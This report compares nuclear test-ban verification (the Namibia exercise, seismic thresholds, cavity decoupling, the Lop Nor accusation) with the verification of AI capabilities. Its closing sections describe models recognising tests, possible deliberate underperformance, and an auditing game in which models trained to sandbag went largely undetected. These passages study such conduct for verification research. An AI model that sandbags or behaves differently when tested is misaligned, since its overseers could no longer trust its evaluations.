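### Rehearsing in Namibia

The treaty still needs nine ratifications before any inspections can take place, so for now the CTBTO practises them through exercises. Its first three large exercises were in Kazakhstan in 2008, Jordan in 2014 and Namibia from 10 October to 20 November 2026. In Namibia, inspectors searched part of the Erongo region on the Atlantic coast.

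About 250 people took part, with roughly 150 tonnes of equipment, according to Xinhua's *Namibia hosts first African nuclear test verification exercise* (2026). They were based in the coastal town of Swakopmund. *N$150m nuclear field exercise kicks off in Erongo* (Hartman, 2026) puts the search area at about 900 square kilometres, close to the legal maximum. It included a working uranium mine, dry riverbeds and soil naturally rich in uranium (Namib Times, *Nuclear Monitoring Exercise Puts Erongo in Global Spotlight*, 2026). Inspectors there can't treat every high radiation reading as suspicious.

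An outside group of experts wrote a scenario around an imaginary explosion, chose the sites and prepared artificial data for the instruments. Summers and Bramnik explain in *On-Site Inspection Integrated Field Exercise in 2026 (IFE26)* that the organisers also planned interruptions to speed up, disturb or steer the inspection team. Without these, the inspectors might never have reached some of the procedures the exercise was supposed to test.

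Robert Floyd, the head of the CTBTO, described the roles in an interview with the Russian newspaper Коммерсантъ, *«Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям»* (2026). One group played the inspectors, another played the inspected state, and others represented the countries that had requested the inspection. The participants came from more than 60 countries, and Floyd confirmed that Russians were among them. The CTBTO (2025) had also planned for external evaluators.

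The earlier exercises tested fewer techniques. Summers and Bramnik compare what teams used in Kazakhstan and Jordan with what the organisers expected to have ready for Namibia:

| Technique | Kazakhstan, 2008 | Jordan, 2014 | Planned for Namibia, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listening for aftershocks | Full, 30 stations | Full, 50 stations | Full, with data sent by radio or similar link |
| Measuring gamma rays | Limited | Full | Full |
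| Measuring radioactive xenon | None | Full or partial | Full |
| Measuring argon-37 | Demonstration only | Full or partial | Laboratory analysis; field equipment still in development |
| Ground-penetrating radar | Limited | Full | Full |
| Surveys with artificial seismic waves | None | Partial | Full |
| Drilling | None | None | Concept only |

Argon-37 is a radioactive gas that forms when neutrons from an explosion hit calcium in the rock. Half of it is left after 35 days, so it can still be there when inspectors arrive. Drilling could provide the most direct evidence, a sample from the cavity, but no team practised it in either of the first two exercises.

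The team in Jordan found what the organisers had hidden. It used satellite images, flights, seismometers and radiation measurements to narrow the search to more than 20 areas, according to Global Issues' *Searching for Evidence of a Nuclear Test* (2014). In one, it detected radioactive substances that indicated a nuclear explosion, and surveys of the ground there were consistent with a recent underground blast. A later comparison of the Kazakh and Jordanian exercises recommended improving logistics and the ways of combining data, according to Open Nuclear Network's *Federica Petrucci Co-Authored a CTBTO Research Fellowship Paper*.

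Floyd gave no findings from Namibia when he spoke to Коммерсантъ, four days before the exercise ended. A good result would show that a team can search a large area in the time allowed, protect its samples from tampering and negotiate with a difficult host. It would be much less useful for judging the chance of finding a real test, because a government that had spent years hiding one would not have left evidence out for inspectors to find.

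## Detection thresholds and the dispute over Lop Nor

In February 2026 the United States accused China of setting off a secret nuclear explosion in June 2020 near Lop Nor, its test site in the western desert. Seismometers recorded a signal that day, but it was too faint for independent experts to tell whether it came from an explosion or a small earthquake. The event was below the monitoring network's detection threshold, which is the size of the smallest event the network can detect with a stated probability.

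### How small an event the stations can find

A station detects an event only if the P-wave stands out from the background noise. *Detection Capability of IMS Primary and Auxiliary Seismic Stations* (2009), from the Norwegian research institute NORSAR, sets the threshold at three times the strength of the noise, or about half a unit above it on the logarithmic magnitude scale.

Researchers found each station's threshold from events whose magnitudes they already knew from the whole network. If an earthquake of magnitude 4.2 produced a wave ten times as strong as the station's noise, one of magnitude 3.2 would have matched the noise. Adding half a magnitude unit to 3.2 gives a threshold of 3.7.

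The seismologists applied this method to ARCES, an array in northern Norway, using earthquakes in a part of China about 6,300 kilometres away. The events that ARCES detected gave an average threshold of magnitude 3.55. This made the array look more sensitive than it was, because it detected small events mostly when the noise was low or the rocks along the way carried the wave unusually well. When they allowed for the events it had missed, the threshold rose to 3.67. Given how much they assumed conditions vary, ARCES had a 50% chance of detecting an event of that magnitude, and a 90% chance only at about 4.1.

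One station can give only a rough location. The usual threshold for the network is therefore the magnitude at which there is a 90% chance that at least three primary stations will detect the event. Suppose six stations are close enough to help, and each independently has a 50% chance of detecting an event. At least one will detect it 98% of the time, but three or more will do so only 66% of the time. If a slightly larger event raises each station's chance to 70%, the chance of three or more detections rises to 93%. Accepting events that only one station recorded would lower the threshold, but it would let in many more false events, and inspectors would seldom know where to look.

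The threshold varies from place to place and from hour to hour. Waves from a large earthquake can hide a small event, and a breakdown at an important station can leave a gap in coverage. The threshold also depends heavily on how far away the stations are. Western seismologists relying on distant stations missed 26 nuclear explosions at the Soviet test site near Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2002). Most were smaller than a kiloton, the energy of 1,000 tonnes of TNT. Researchers found them only after the Soviet Union broke up and recordings from nearby stations became available.

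Detecting an event is also easier than identifying it. The Academy says, as a rough rule, distant stations can identify an event only if it is about half a magnitude unit above the detection threshold. For nearby stations, the two thresholds may be almost the same.

### From magnitude to yield

Governments care about an explosion's yield, the energy it released, but seismologists measure its magnitude. The Academy gives a formula that links the two, based on Soviet tests in hard rock at Semipalatinsk:

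magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀(yield in kilotons)

An explosion of 1 kiloton therefore has a magnitude of 4.45, and one of 10 kilotons has a magnitude of 5.2. Ten times the yield adds only 0.75 because testers usually bury larger bombs deeper, where less of the energy turns into seismic waves. For small explosions at a fixed depth, the Academy prefers magnitude = 4.4 + log₁₀(yield). The two formulas nearly agree at 1 kiloton but diverge for smaller explosions. At magnitude 3, the first gives a yield of 12 tonnes and the second gives 40 tonnes.

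The constants also depend on the rock. At the northern part of Novaya Zemlya, Russia's Arctic test site, the 4.45 drops to about 4.25, which nearly doubles the yield seismologists infer from the same reading. Soft rock can absorb so much energy that an explosion has to be ten or more times larger to produce the same magnitude. In clay or water, an explosion a tenth of the size may be enough. The United States and the Soviet Union argued for years about the right constants for each other's test sites, until they began to cooperate on measurements, including a joint experiment in 1988.

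### The official threshold and the North Korean tests

The network's designers aimed to monitor explosions down to about 1 kiloton, although the Academy notes that nobody formally specified this. The CTBTO now gives a figure of about 500 tonnes, roughly 3% of the Hiroshima bomb (Floyd 2026, *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO*). Halving the yield lowers the seismic magnitude by only about 0.2.

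In 2002 the Academy calculated that the finished network would detect explosions of 30 to 60 tonnes in hard rock across most of Europe, Asia and North Africa, much smaller than the CTBTO's figure. Part of the difference is that the CTBTO's figure is for the whole world, and its later wording refers to identifying explosions rather than detecting them. Routine practice may explain more of it. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, counted the events in the IDC's reviewed bulletin for a wide region around Lop Nor. The bulletin increasingly misses real events below a magnitude of about 4.0. By the Academy's two formulas, that magnitude corresponds to an explosion of 250 to 400 tonnes, which is much closer to the CTBTO's figure than to the Academy's forecast.

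The CTBTO has not always mentioned a threshold. In October 2025, its Executive Secretary, Robert Floyd, said that the network "can and will detect any nuclear weapon test explosion" (*Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO*, 2025). By April 2026, he was telling reporters that the CTBTO was "way less confident" below 500 tonnes, according to Rudaw.

The network detected all six of North Korea's declared tests. The magnitudes below are the IDC's, and the yields come from the Semipalatinsk formula.

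| Date | Magnitude | Yield from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 9 October 2006 | 4.1 | 340 tonnes |
| 25 May 2009 | 4.5 | 1.2 kilotons |
| 12 February 2013 | 4.9 | 4 kilotons |
| 6 January 2016 | 4.8 | 3 kilotons |
| 9 September 2016 | 5.1 | 7 kilotons |
| 3 September 2017 | 6.1 | 160 kilotons |

Many published estimates are higher, partly because North Korea dug its tunnels deep under a mountain. Even so, the 2006 explosion was close to today's official threshold, and the network detected it when only partly built. But North Korea announced its tests and made no known attempt to muffle them, so they are weak evidence of how well the network would detect a test that a state was trying to hide.

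On 13 May 1998, India announced two tests of less than a kiloton each. India wanted the world to believe it had carried them out, but seismic data could not confirm them. Stations that had clearly recorded a larger Indian test two days earlier found no signal, and the Academy calculated that any signal must have been at least 500 times smaller than the one from the earlier test.

### Muffling an explosion in a cavity

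A bomb packed tightly into rock melts and crushes the rock around it and sends out strong seismic waves. If the bomb is in the middle of a large cavity, most of the energy goes into raising the pressure of the gas inside. As long as the walls flex without breaking, the waves outside are much weaker, an effect seismologists call decoupling.

The United States tried muffling a nuclear explosion in 1966 by setting off 380 tonnes in a Mississippi salt dome, in a cavity left by an earlier nuclear explosion. The signal was about 70 times weaker than normal. In 1976 the Soviet Union set off 8 to 10 kilotons in a salt cavity that was too small to muffle it fully, and the signal was only about 15 times weaker. According to the Academy, stations as far away as Canada picked it up. Kitov says that what appears to be the same test was hidden from foreign seismologists, but the Academy's account is more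 specific and gives a magnitude of 4.1.

Nobody is known to have decoupled a nuclear explosion in hard rock, which is much more common than thick salt. In a 2012 report, the National Academies expected decoupling in hard rock to reduce the seismic signal by a factor of only 20 to 40 (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*). Radioactive gas can also escape through cracks in the rock.

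The digging would be hard to hide from satellites. Fully decoupling a 1-kiloton explosion in salt a kilometre down takes a spherical cavity about 25 metres in radius. The volume needed grows in proportion to the yield, so 380 tonnes would take a radius of about 18 metres. The tester would have to remove about 25,000 cubic metres of material, enough to fill ten Olympic swimming pools. It would also have to predict the yield correctly, because a larger explosion than expected could crack the cavity walls and expose the test.

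The Academy concluded that nobody could reliably hide a test larger than 1 or 2 kilotons. It rejected the figure of 7 kilotons, obtained by multiplying a 100-tonne detection threshold by 70, because the tester would have to overcome all the difficulties of concealment at once. Hiding a test among mining blasts would not raise the limit much, because a nuclear explosion without a cavity could be no larger than about a tenth of the staggered blast meant to cover it.

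### The accusation against China

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the American under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had carried out nuclear explosive tests, including one on 22 June 2020. He said China was also "preparing for tests with designated yields in the hundreds of tons" (quoted in Michigan Public, 2026) and had used decoupling to conceal its activities. Liang calls this the first direct American accusation that China had violated its test ban obligations. In 2019 the State Department had expressed only concerns.

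Floyd responded for the CTBTO the same day, saying that its network had not detected any event consistent with a nuclear test at that time and that more detailed analysis had not changed this finding.

On 11 February Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian called the accusation "completely groundless" and said the United States was inventing an excuse to resume its own tests. Donald Trump had announced in October 2025 that the United States would test "on an equal basis" with others. China's ambassador in Vienna, Li Song, cited Floyd's statement in China's defence, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026). But a network with a threshold of 500 tonnes could not rule out a smaller test, especially one set off in a cavity to muffle it.

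On 17 February another State Department official, Christopher Yeaw, said that a station in Kazakhstan, about 720 kilometres from Lop Nor, had recorded an event of magnitude 2.75. He saw very little possibility that it was anything but "a singular explosion" (Al Arabiya, *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test*, 2026). He would not estimate its yield or say whether the United States had evidence beyond the seismic readings (Brumfiel, *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*, 2026).

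If the event was an explosion, the Academy's formulas give these yields for magnitude 2.75:

| Reduction by the cavity | Semipalatinsk formula | Fixed-depth formula |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 tonnes | 22 tonnes |
| 20 times | 110 tonnes | 450 tonnes |
| 40 times | 220 tonnes | 900 tonnes |
| 70 times | 380 tonnes | 1,600 tonnes |

Even this range is too narrow. Seismologists fitted the Semipalatinsk formula mainly to explosions at a different site that were at least hundreds of times larger. The table also treats decoupling as a reduction in apparent yield, as Liang does, while the Academy defines it as a reduction in the seismic signal. Under the Academy's definition, a 70-fold reduction gives nearly 1,600 tonnes on the Semipalatinsk formula too.

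The magnitude is uncertain. The US Geological Survey's catalogue gives a magnitude of 4.1 for a larger event that day, about 200 kilometres from the test site. The IDC gives 3.87 for what is almost certainly the same event, since the times match. Under the Semipalatinsk formula, that difference would change an estimated yield by a factor of two.

Published yield estimates also vary. Ben Dando, NORSAR's head of seismology, told Brumfiel that the event would correspond to perhaps tens of tons without a cavity, and to hundreds of tons or even a kilotonne with one. *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (Osugi, 2026) reports that NORSAR's own analysis gave 3 to 15 tonnes.

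The largest figures probably assume too much muffling. Liang notes that China's earlier tests at Lop Nor were in granite or other rock, where a 70-fold reduction is unlikely. Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, call the area suitable for decoupling because it includes a salt lake. But salt on a lake bed does not mean there is a thick salt deposit beneath the test tunnels.

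### What the shared data could and could not show

Also on 17 February, the CTBTO said its network had detected two very small seismic events at 9:18 UTC, 12 seconds apart, and gave approximate coordinates for each (Floyd, 2026). Floyd said they were far below 500 tonnes, so the data alone could not establish their cause with confidence. This is compatible with the CTBTO's first statement, since a signal too weak to interpret cannot usefully be called "consistent with" a nuclear test. But Osugi finds it unclear why the CTBTO left the events out of that statement, which China had already used in its defence.

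The coordinates given for the two events are about 59 kilometres apart, and Osugi places both more than 100 kilometres from the test site. Taken literally, these locations would count against Yeaw's claim of a single explosion at Lop Nor. But according to Osugi, NORSAR found that only the Kazakh station had detected the events, so no one could locate them precisely. A location from one station depends on the direction its array measures, and at a distance of 720 kilometres, a five-degree error shifts the location sideways by 63 kilometres. The treaty limits an inspection area to 50 kilometres across, so even if it had been in force, one inspection could not have covered both points.

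NORSAR published its findings on 19 February. It found P-waves that were strong compared with the S-waves, as an explosion would produce, but warned that an earthquake can look similar when only one good station has recorded it. Liang quotes NORSAR's conclusion that it "cannot confirm or refute the allegation". This conclusion is more cautious than either government's position and fits the evidence better.

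Satellite images did not help much. Rodgers and Bermudez, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, compared images of the northern tunnel area from 26 March and 25 June 2020, three days after the alleged test, and saw no significant change. They point out that the test could have taken place elsewhere on the large site, or in one of those tunnels without leaving visible traces.

Kitov, who helped write the technical account by Coyne and colleagues, searched the seismic recordings from 21 to 23 June for wave patterns similar to those of 76 known events in the region. The IDC's usual software looks for any sudden rise above the noise. Events close to each other send waves through much the same rock, so a weak event can resemble an earlier, stronger one even when noise nearly hides it. Kitov estimates that this method is about ten times more sensitive.

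The search found 30 candidate events, 12 of them on 22 June. Only one of these was in the reviewed bulletin, and it was too large to be the alleged test. The times of day suggested to Kitov that most were mining blasts or other industrial activity. No analyst had reviewed the results, and Kitov does not discuss the two events at 9:18. The method works best when the known event is within a few kilometres of the unknown one. Kitov took the known events from a catalogue that begins in 2003, seven years after China's last declared test, so they probably included no nuclear explosion at Lop Nor. Recordings of the old tests might allow a better search. Liang cites two experts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory who think such recordings could reveal new explosions of a few tons at known test sites.

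The dispute remains unresolved. American intelligence agencies believe that China carried out a series of very small tests, according to a Washington Post article summarised in UNITED24 Media's *Is China Quietly Testing Nuclear Weapons Despite the Global Ban*. *China's Secret Nuclear Tests*, from the German foreign policy institute SWP, accepts that the seismic evidence is inconclusive but urges Germany to take the accusation seriously, partly because China has not explained itself convincingly. However, the event may have been a small earthquake, in which case China would have nothing to explain. In September the Wall Street Journal reported confidential talks between the American and Chinese governments about China's arsenal, amid American doubts about China's compliance with the test ban, according to Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026).

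### An explosion in a Nevada tunnel

On 30 September 2026 the United States set off chemical explosives in a tunnel at its former nuclear test site in Nevada. The main aim was to get better at detecting decoupled explosions, according to NNSA (2026), the agency that looks after American nuclear weapons. Its researchers measured ground motion, sound and electromagnetic signals, and released tracer gases, which can show how radioactive gas from a nuclear test might leak out. The agency's announcement did not give the size of the explosion or any results, but it repeated the accusation about June 2020, which China had called "entirely unfounded" (Singh, 2026, *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability*).

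American researchers had already set off an explosion equivalent to 16.3 tons of TNT in the same tunnel in October 2023, according to the Seismological Society of America's *New Nevada Experiments Will Improve Monitoring of Nuclear Explosions* (2024). It was the first of a series designed to compare explosions packed against the rock with partly and fully decoupled ones. If the researchers know the size of each charge, they can directly measure how much a cavity in hard rock weakens the signal. This could narrow the range of estimates for the June 2020 event, but it would not show whether the event was nuclear, or even an explosion.

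The Academy's formulas would give the 2023 explosion a magnitude between 2.6 and 3.1, although Nevada's rock may behave differently. A legal chemical explosion can therefore look about as large as the event that led to the accusation against China, and a rival could suspect the United States on similar evidence.

A host that sets off only chemical explosions might be able to offer better proof of this. A nuclear explosion releases a burst of neutrinos, particles that pass through rock almost unimpeded. *Neutrino monitoring of explosions for excluding fission yield* (2026) proposes placing a detector near a chemical explosion to show that no such burst occurred. The detector could be physically separate from the experiment, which would help protect the host's secrets. But the host would have to allow the detector near the site beforehand, so it could not settle a dispute about a past explosion.

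### Whether undetectable tests matter

The treaty bans even explosions too small for its sensors to detect. Negotiators often call verification adequate if it would reveal any militarily important violation in time for the other side to respond. By this standard, a government can accept missing violations that would gain its rival little. An AI agreement would require the same kind of judgement. In the earlier example, two states testing a model's knowledge of biological weapons had to agree that a model scoring 35% was harmless before they could choose a pass mark.

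One argument that small nuclear tests matter is that weapons designers learn from them. According to the 2012 report that Liang summarises, tests below 100 tons can help with safety and with simple low-yield weapons. Between 100 tons and 1 kiloton, a state can improve its warhead designs, check some new ones and test compact weapons. Rodgers and Bermudez suggest that China might want smaller warheads so that it can fit several on one missile. Tong Zhao, who studies China's nuclear programme at the Carnegie Endowment, told Brumfiel that China might also want low-yield weapons for a limited war with the United States.

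China has declared only 45 nuclear tests, compared with more than 1,000 by the United States, so it has more to learn from each new one. If China cheated below the detection threshold while the United States obeyed the ban, the gap in knowledge would narrow. Yeaw argued that states don't take such risks unless they expect to gain a lot. This is a reason to worry about cheating if it happened, but it isn't evidence that China cheated.

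On the other side, the Academy argued in 2002 that only states with long experience of nuclear weapons could hope to hide a test. A beginner would struggle to predict the yield and contain the gas, so the network is a serious obstacle to new nuclear powers even if it can't detect every test. An experienced state would often need a series of tests, and each one adds to the risk of detection. If each test has a 20% chance of being detected, the chance of detecting at least one of five is 67%, assuming that the chances are independent. Spies, satellites and the thousands of seismometers that scientists run for other purposes could also expose a test.

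The size of the explosion is therefore central to the argument. At 5 tonnes, the June 2020 event would have been useful mainly for safety work and simple designs, while at several hundred tonnes it could have helped China develop new warheads. The seismic recordings alone can't establish the size, because the estimate depends on whether the explosion took place in a cavity, and nobody outside China has seen one. Repeated tests of a few hundred tonnes are the most worrying possibility, because an experienced state might be able to hide them and could learn a good deal from them.

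Rodgers and Bermudez suggest that if the United States insists on testing, the nuclear powers could permit very small explosions, perhaps below 500 tons, and monitor them openly. This would bring the legal limit closer to what the network can identify, but it would allow some of the tests that concern supporters of a stricter ban. It would also create arguments about explosions near the limit, because a magnitude error of 0.2 could make a 500-ton explosion look like anything from 270 to 920 tons on the Semipalatinsk formula. A ban on all explosions avoids arguments about size, but governments can still disagree about which tiny experiments count. Rodgers and Bermudez say the treaty has no agreed definition of a nuclear test, while Liang says the negotiators all understood it to ban any self-sustaining chain reaction. Rodgers and Bermudez also propose that the United States, Russia and China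 visit each other's test sites, where seismologists could reduce the error if the hosts let them record explosions of known size.

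## What an AI evaluation can and cannot measure

An AI model's abilities can't be detected from a distance, as an explosion can, and they are hard to detect even with access to the model. A dangerous model is stored as a file of numbers much like a harmless model's, and nobody can reliably tell from the numbers what a model can do. Evaluators have to run the model on a task that requires the ability and check the result. Their method resembles that of test-ban inspectors, who may send seismic waves into the ground to look for a cavity. If evaluators choose the task badly, they can miss an ability the model has.

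Like a seismic network, an evaluation should have a detection threshold, meaning the weakest dangerous ability it has a 90% chance of revealing. This threshold is hard to specify because a score depends on the testers' choices as well as on the model. Testers choose the tasks, the number of attempts, how many tokens (pieces of words) the model may read and write, and the harness, which is the program that passes the model information and carries out its actions. Changing any of these can give the same weights a very different score.

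### Why floor claims are the easy case

Many problems have solutions that are easier to check than to find, which helps a verifier with floor claims. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that on 23 November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture about the limits of algebraic calculation that had been open since the late 1970s. Both proofs come in a version for Lean, a program that checks every step of a mathematical argument, so anyone can check them without having the models that wrote them. A mathematician still has to read the statement of the theorem to be sure that Lean checked the right one, but that is much less work than finding the proof.

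A rival can't tell from the proofs how many people helped, how many attempts failed or how many chips the companies used. This matters because a model that can produce such a proof by itself in an afternoon is more capable than one that needs a research team and a large data centre for months.

A verifier can remove some of this doubt by writing new problems, so that the prover can't have prepared the answers, and by setting a deadline. If a state receives 500 hard problems at noon and returns correct solutions by one o'clock, human experts probably didn't write them. Luck is easy to rule out too, since someone who guesses at 20 questions with four options each will get 15 or more right only about four times in a million. If the prover does cheat by adding human experts, the verifier still learns something about what the rival state can do, though less about the model.

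The prover in a demonstration may also choose the conditions that suit the model best. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model released in September 2026, reported that the model scored 99.9% on the ARC-AGI-3 test. ARC Prize, which runs the test, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model scored 62.7% under its standard conditions. The higher figure is fair as a floor claim, since the model did solve the problems. But a state that had offered the lower figure as a ceiling would have been wrong by about 37 points.

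### What a run of failures proves

If a tester asks a model 300 times to carry out a dangerous task and it fails every time, the tester can say with 95% confidence that its true success rate is below about 1%. If the rate were 1%, the chance of 300 failures would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. More generally, after *n* failures and no successes, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

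A 1% limit on a model's success rate may be too high to reassure anyone. A model that succeeds on average once in 1,000 attempts has a 74% chance of failing all 300 test attempts, and a user who then makes 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 attempts without a success, which can be expensive. In the hacking challenges used in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), one attempt could use 50 million tokens, so 3,000 could use 150 billion.

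A rare success matters more if the user can recognise it. A hacker who tries 1,000 attacks knows at once if one has worked and can ignore the rest. Someone with 1,000 sets of instructions for growing a pathogen may need months in a laboratory to find the right one. McFadyen and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, measured a similar effect with harmless questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, letting models submit further answers raised their success rate by 25 points when the testers told them whether each answer was right, but by only 9 points when they didn't. An estimate of the most an unaided user could achieve with a model may therefore be too low for someone who can check its answers.

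The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent. A missing tool or a badly worded instruction could make all 300 fail for the same reason, in which case the tester has in effect made only one attempt. The 1% limit applies only to the model as this tester ran it, and a more skilful tester might have found a higher success rate.

### How much better elicitation can add

Elicitation is the use of prompting, tools and extra training to get the best performance from a model. The elicitation gap is the difference between the performance testers got and what someone else could get from the same weights.

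ARC-AGI-3 has provided some of the clearest measurements of this gap. It consists of puzzle games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the aim. People can solve all of them. OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol had solved open problems in mathematics but did badly on these games. In July 2026 OpenAI, puzzled by the result, looked for a cause in the test's official harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters.

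GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when OpenAI kept the model's reasoning and compressed old messages instead of deleting them. The model also wrote only a sixth as many tokens, according to *OpenAI两项改进让GPT-5.6 Sol在AI基准ARC-AGI-3上提分188%* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes one game in which no leading model on the public leaderboard had got past the first level. With the new settings, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels. The first result could be this misleading without the developer or the model hiding anything.

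The gap between harnesses did not close as the models improved. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, scored 100% with a harness adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, according to the ARC Prize results in Mowshowitz (2026), *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. For the earlier GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize also varied how much the model reasoned before acting. On the standard harness, it scored 38.6% at medium reasoning effort, which cost about $48,000, and 62.7% at maximum effort, which cost only about $26,000 because the model needed fewer moves. A tester who chose medium effort to save money would therefore have paid more for a much less accurate measure of the model's ability. On the adapted harness, the model scored at least 98% at every setting from medium upwards.

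These results come from one kind of puzzle, and scores on other tests change less. McFadyen and colleagues ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five tests with much larger token budgets than usual. They summarised earlier parts of long conversations to save space and let the models submit answers repeatedly. They deliberately kept these methods simple, so a determined state could probably get better performance from the models.

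| Test | Models | What changed | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra | Standard harness to adapted harness | 37 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard harness to adapted harness | 30 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Two settings in the harness | 25 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Six models | 64,000 tokens to 5 million | 12 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | Six models | 1 million tokens to 10 million | 12 |
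| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | Six models | 7.3 million tokens to 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Six models | 16 million tokens to 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | Six models | 16,000 tokens to 10 million | 0.3 |

The averages hide large differences between models, and the FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems, so solving one more adds eight points. The gains on the two software tests may be small partly because the usual budgets were already generous. But HealthBench's score hardly moved even though its budget grew more than 600-fold, so for some abilities a test with a modest budget may come close to showing the best a model can do, at least with this harness.

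Hacking does not look like one of those abilities. On a set of 71 security challenges, all ten models that the institute tested were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. On a longer simulated attack with 32 steps, three of five models were still improving at 100 million. If a model's success rate is still rising when the tokens run out, the test gives only a lower bound on the model's ability.

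A treaty could require testers to keep raising the token budget until the score levelled off. McFadyen and colleagues count a curve as nearly flat if, at its current rate, ten times as many tokens would add less than one percentage point to the score. But they warn that a curve may flatten because of the set-up rather than because the model has reached its limit. A harness that deletes the model's reasoning could produce a flat curve at any budget. They also found that newer models usually did better than older ones at large budgets, where they solved harder tasks. A fixed budget that was adequate when two states signed an agreement might therefore understate the capabilities of each new generation by more than the last.

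In the earlier biological example, 1,000 questions and a maximum passing score of 40% were enough to distinguish a dangerous model, at 45%, from a harmless one, at 35%. Now suppose the testers' set-up lowers the dangerous model's score by 12 points, the average reduction on Humanity's Last Exam. The dangerous model then scores about 33%, slightly below the harmless one, and passes almost every time. Asking 10,000 questions would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

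### When a model recognises the test

A model may also do worse than it could because it recognises that someone is testing it. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. They collected 746 records of conversations and computer tasks, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. After each record, they asked the model up to five questions, such as whether the requester already seemed to know what a good answer would look like. They chose the questions separately for each model, because a set that worked well on one could do little better than chance on another.

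One measure of how well a model can tell tests from real use is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use. A model that guesses gets 0.5, and a perfect one gets 1. The 12 models tested scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each closed family did best. Google's score rose from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.87 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The real-use records came from public collections, which may not resemble what people usually ask of these models.

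Li and colleagues treat these figures as an upper limit because they reason that a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to recognise one unprompted. But this holds only if the models answer honestly, which nobody has tested. Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple statistical classifier used this activity to separate test prompts from real ones, scoring above 0.7 for each of six models. This shows that the models hold information about the difference, but not that they use it.

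The evidence on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one study in which altering models' awareness of being tested changed their behaviour on safety tests, though the size and direction of the change varied by model. It also cites a study in which adding or removing a model's remarks about being tested had little or no effect on its answers. Much of this research concerns whether a model behaves well, whereas a ceiling claim concerns what it can do. A model that recognises an ability test might hold back or cheat to raise its score.

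If a model recognises that it is being tested, the result can be useless to the people who have to rely on it. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment (roughly, whether it pursues the aims its developers intended) because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. The evaluator could have reported how the model behaved, but not what that behaviour showed about its alignment.

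OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra had, and that it did slightly worse on one group of biological tests, which measure an ability governments care about. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, worried about possible sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, though more as a general concern than because of these scores. A small drop could equally come from chance, or from training that favoured other subjects. The scores alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, just as one station's faint recording wasn't enough to tell an explosion from an earthquake near Lop Nor.

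### An experiment in finding hidden ability

Models can underperform on purpose, which is called sandbagging, and a developer can train them to do so. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether experts could detect it. A red team prepared five models, two that would hide some of their ability during tests and three that were honest. Some of the five, including honest ones, also had odd habits such as switching languages mid-reasoning. A blue team of three or four people had to find the two sandbaggers without knowing how the red team had made them.

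In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to question the models and examine their internal activity, but it could not train them. It classified one of the five models correctly. It put the probability of sandbagging above 90% for all three honest models, and the only model it judged safe to release was one of the two real sandbaggers.

In the second phase, the team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models on a few correct answers. The training exposed the sandbagger that the team had recommended for release and cleared one honest model. But the team also lost confidence in its correct suspicion of the other sandbagger, so it ended with two correct verdicts out of five. The researchers think the team could have caught the other sandbagger with time to train it on the relevant task.

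Someone tossing a coin for each model would get two or fewer right half the time, so these results can't show how often such a team would generally succeed. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that one blue team and ten models, including five from an easier practice round, are too few for any statistical guarantee. The experiment does show that competent people with a good deal of access can be confidently wrong in both directions. Under an arms agreement, this team would have missed one violation and made three false accusations.

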